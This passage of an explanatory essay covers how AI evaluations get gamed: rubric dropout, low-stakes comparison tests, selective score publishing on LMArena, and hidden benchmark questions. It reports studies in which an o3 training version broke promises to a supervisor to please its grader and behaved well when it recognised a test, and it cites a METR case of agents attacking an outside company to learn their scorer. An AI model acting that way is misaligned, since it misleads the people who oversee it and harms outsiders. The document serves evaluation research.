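The coin toss is most likely to work better when the two tasks are almost equally easy for the worker and the measurements are precise. Even then, it outperforms only contracts in which pay rises linearly with each score. A more complicated published contract could provide the same incentives for less money, but Ederer and his co-authors object that workers would find it hard to understand. This objection matters less in training, because an algorithm can be trained on a reward without understanding it.

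The argument applies to a vendor whose sales depend on one test, but not to a training algorithm that maximises average reward over thousands of questions regardless of risk. If grounding counts on a random half of the questions, the effect on training is about the same as giving grounding half the weight on every question. Developers who use random selection in training therefore need another justification for it.

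### Removing criteria at random during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested rubric training with randomly selected criteria. At each training step, they removed a new random share of a question's criteria and calculated the reward from the rest. They scored all 16 sampled answers to a question on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards were comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to held-out test questions. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

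| Criteria removed | Science, peak | Science, late | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. A developer that used the full rubric but stopped at the peak, around step 200, would have had a better model than one that used dropout and kept training. But it would have needed the stronger judge or another held-out measure to find the peak, because the training reward did not show the decline.

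Removing more criteria isn't always better. At 60% dropout, the late medical score was 27.7, slightly worse than with none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

Almost all these results come from single training runs. The researchers repeated one dropout set-up, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on medicine with half the criteria removed. Its two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric. The small medical gains in the table could therefore be due to chance, but the 7-point gain in science is less likely to be.

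Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works by adding noise to the reward. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, removing criteria at random changes only the scale of an answer's average advantage. But the advantage varies most from step to step for answers that depend on a single criterion. An answer that beats its rivals only because it contains a disclaimer loses its lead whenever the disclaimer criterion is removed, while a generally better answer wins under almost any selection of criteria. The researchers present this explanation as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

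The noise does little if several criteria reward the same thing. Suppose three criteria for the nurse's question all reward advice to consult a pharmacist, in slightly different words. If each has an independent 50% chance of removal at each step, all three are removed at only 12.5% of steps (0.5³), so the assistant can earn credit for a stock sentence about pharmacists at the other 87.5%. If the developer always removes or keeps the three together, that share falls to 50%.

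The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed whole groups. This raised the late scores of the 8-billion-parameter model by a further 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine. In the set-up they ran twice with each method, the average score was 25.5 when they removed groups and 24.7 when they removed single criteria, so the advantage may be small.

A hospital that draws two metrics at random from a list of six would have the same problem. If four of the six are judges that overrate answers containing the same phrase, 93% of draws will include at least one of those judges.

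Hiding the criteria completely may not keep them secret either, because each score reveals something about them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave a language model another model's answers and scores, and asked it to rewrite that model's instructions to raise the scores. In one task, half the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint. The rewritten instructions often described this loophole plainly, although the language model had seen only examples and scores. In most runs the researchers had told it to look for loopholes, but a vendor could do the same. A hospital can limit this by giving each vendor one overall mark instead of a score for every answer.

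### A second test with low stakes

When secrecy fails to prevent gaming, comparing scores with those on a low-stakes test can help detect it, as research on schools shows. Scores on a test rose when Chicago's public schools attached serious consequences to it, but Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found no comparable gains on a low-stakes state exam. The improvement came largely from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from greater student effort. Teachers also shifted attention away from low-stakes subjects such as science and social studies.

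A researcher at the think tank RAND explained in Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) that gains may be inflated if scores rise sharply on the test that matters to people but not on another test. For example, the judge's grounding score for the medical assistant might rise from 70 to 82, while the score pharmacists give it on fresh questions rises from 70 to 73. If the two scales are comparable, 9 of the 12 points gained with the judge don't appear in the pharmacists' score.

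Such a gap is a reason to investigate rather than proof of gaming. Chicago's students may have tried less hard on an exam that didn't count, and the pharmacists' questions may have covered less familiar medicines. A held-out measure therefore has to cover the same construct at a similar difficulty. It also has to avoid the main test's faults. In Mahmoud's experiments, HealthBench shared many of them.

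The state exam was informative partly because little depended on it. If the developer uses the pharmacists' scores to choose among its forty versions, those scores no longer serve as a held-out test. The developer then needs new questions, and preferably different pharmacists, to find out how good the chosen version is.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers may also control which scores the public sees. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena and now Arena), visitors type their own prompts and vote on two answers without knowing which models wrote them. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

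The highest of several scores is partly due to luck, as in regressional Goodhart. Singh's team, which included employees of Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was unremarkable, as Arena pointed out in its reply. But a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still benefit. If the margin is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average.

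Arena estimated a smaller effect, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is consistent with the calculation, because luck matters less when each version gets more votes. Arena also objected to a simulation in the paper. The simulation's results depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The paper reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

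Arena's main defence was that new votes remove the effect of luck as they arrive. They do, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that Arena's voters happen to prefer. Singh's team also submitted two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release based on internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them, although luck may explain part of that gap too.

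Arena considers this kind of selection useful because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The selection helps buyers only if they want what Arena's voters want. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it submitted was customised "to optimize for human preference", according to an extract published by Willison (2025). Someone who downloaded the standard version got a different model from the one Arena had scored.

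Developers can also train on the prompts that Arena's visitors type. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data had little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, without human votes. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data helps on a similar test, but not how much it would raise a model's rating on the live leaderboard.

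Singh's team recommended that Arena publish every score, forbid developers to withdraw results, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena adopted a narrower remedy. In September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced that models tested anonymously before release would be labeled "preliminary" until they received enough new votes. But under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. The label indicates that a score may partly reflect luck, but it doesn't show how many versions the developer tested.

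### Models that respond to the grader

A model can also learn what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures *reward-seeking* by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. One medical assistant might answer well because it aims to help nurses, and another because it aims for a high score. Their test scores can be identical as long as the grader rewards helpful answers.

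To tell such models apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because a model might then recognise that it was being tested and act accordingly.

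They applied this method to two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In separate tests of coding style, the late version also sided more often with the grader against users or company leaders. When the documents described a conflict between users and company leaders instead, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over training, which suggests that it had become more responsive specifically to graders rather than to documents in general. Both versions came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that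 OpenAI released.

Hiding the metrics gives such a model less information, but it can still guess what a grader would reward and pick up unintended clues. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but the late version noticed data about a grader that rewarded even numbers and decided to satisfy the grader.

The models in the experiment learned about their graders from documents. This suggests that a published rubric could also cause gaming by entering a model's training data, even if the model's developer never reads the rubric. One rubric would probably have a much weaker effect than the roughly 20 million tokens of invented documents that each copy was trained on.

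Reward-seeking can make all the metrics in one testing environment fail together. Suppose the medical assistant recognises the hospital's test from the wording of its instructions. It then cites its documents carefully, includes every warning and reports its confidence honestly because it expects graders to reward this. It scores high on grounding, fidelity, safety and calibration, and every judge may have graded the answers correctly, but the scores are misleading because nurses will get different answers outside the test.

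Using separate metrics offers little protection when the assistant can recognise the test, because their errors are no longer independent. If the assistant recognises the test and avoids a fault in 90% of the cases where it would otherwise show it, any number of metrics together can detect the fault in at most 10% of those cases.

Metrics in one environment can also share a technical weakness, such as a log that the model can edit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a METR investigation in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked an outside company, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked.

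At least one measure should therefore come from outside the testing environment. The hospital could have pharmacists review a random sample of the assistant's answers to real questions from nurses. Nothing in the questions or the instructions would reveal that anyone might grade the answers. The developer could also use Højmark's method to check whether the assistant's good behaviour depends on what it believes about graders. This requires retraining the model, which a hospital usually couldn't do itself.

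### Publishing the definition but not the questions

Keeping a test secret also hides the evaluator's mistakes. Outsiders can't check whether the test covers the medicines a ward uses, object to a definition of safety that ignores refusals, or try to reproduce the result. Researchers could run BBQ's questions on dozens of models, which is how they discovered that its accuracy score behaves like a test of reasoning. If BBQ had been secret, companies might still be reporting that score as a measure of bias.

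Secrecy can also protect people who are gaming the test. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data, and warns that strong privacy protections may make harmful manipulation harder to detect. Singh's team faced a similar difficulty with Arena and had to collect thousands of anonymous match-ups to estimate how many private versions each developer was testing.

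Secrecy can also be unfair if some vendors know more than others. Singh's team found no private models from academic labs and inferred that only certain developers knew they could test several versions of a model. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone.

A hospital can avoid many of these drawbacks by publishing the construct and hiding only the questions. It could release the definition of safety, what the definition leaves out, the instructions for writing questions, a few examples and the judge's measured error rates. Nurses and pharmacists could then object to the definition, and vendors would know what to improve. FACTS Grounding already keeps about half of its prompts private. Kim and colleagues recommend combining public and private evaluation with audits. An independent auditor could check that the hospital's hidden questions match its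 published definition.

Hidden questions don't stay hidden for long, however, if the assistant runs on the vendor's computers, because the hospital has to send the vendor every question to test it. Singh and colleagues note that developers who connect their own models to Arena can collect all the prompts those models receive. The hospital's contracts could forbid vendors to keep its questions, but they would be hard to enforce.

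Regularly replacing questions limits the damage and can reveal leaks. Suppose the hospital replaces half of its 400 questions each quarter, and an assistant then answers 90% of the 200 old questions correctly but only 80% of the 200 new ones. The 95% confidence interval for that 10-point gap runs from about 3 to 17 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new questions might be harder. To check, the hospital could test both sets on an older model that predates all the questions and runs on the hospital's own computers. If the older model does equally well on both sets, a leak becomes the more likely explanation. The hospital can then publish the retired questions for outsiders to examine.

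The judge's instructions are harder to handle, because they turn the definition into a score. If the hospital publishes them, vendors can search for phrases that the judge overrates, but if it hides them, critics can't tell whether the judge follows the definition. As a compromise, the hospital could show the current instructions to an auditor and publish them when it replaces the judge. This works only if the new judge has different weaknesses. If the hospital only rewords the instructions and keeps the same underlying model, the old tricks may still work.
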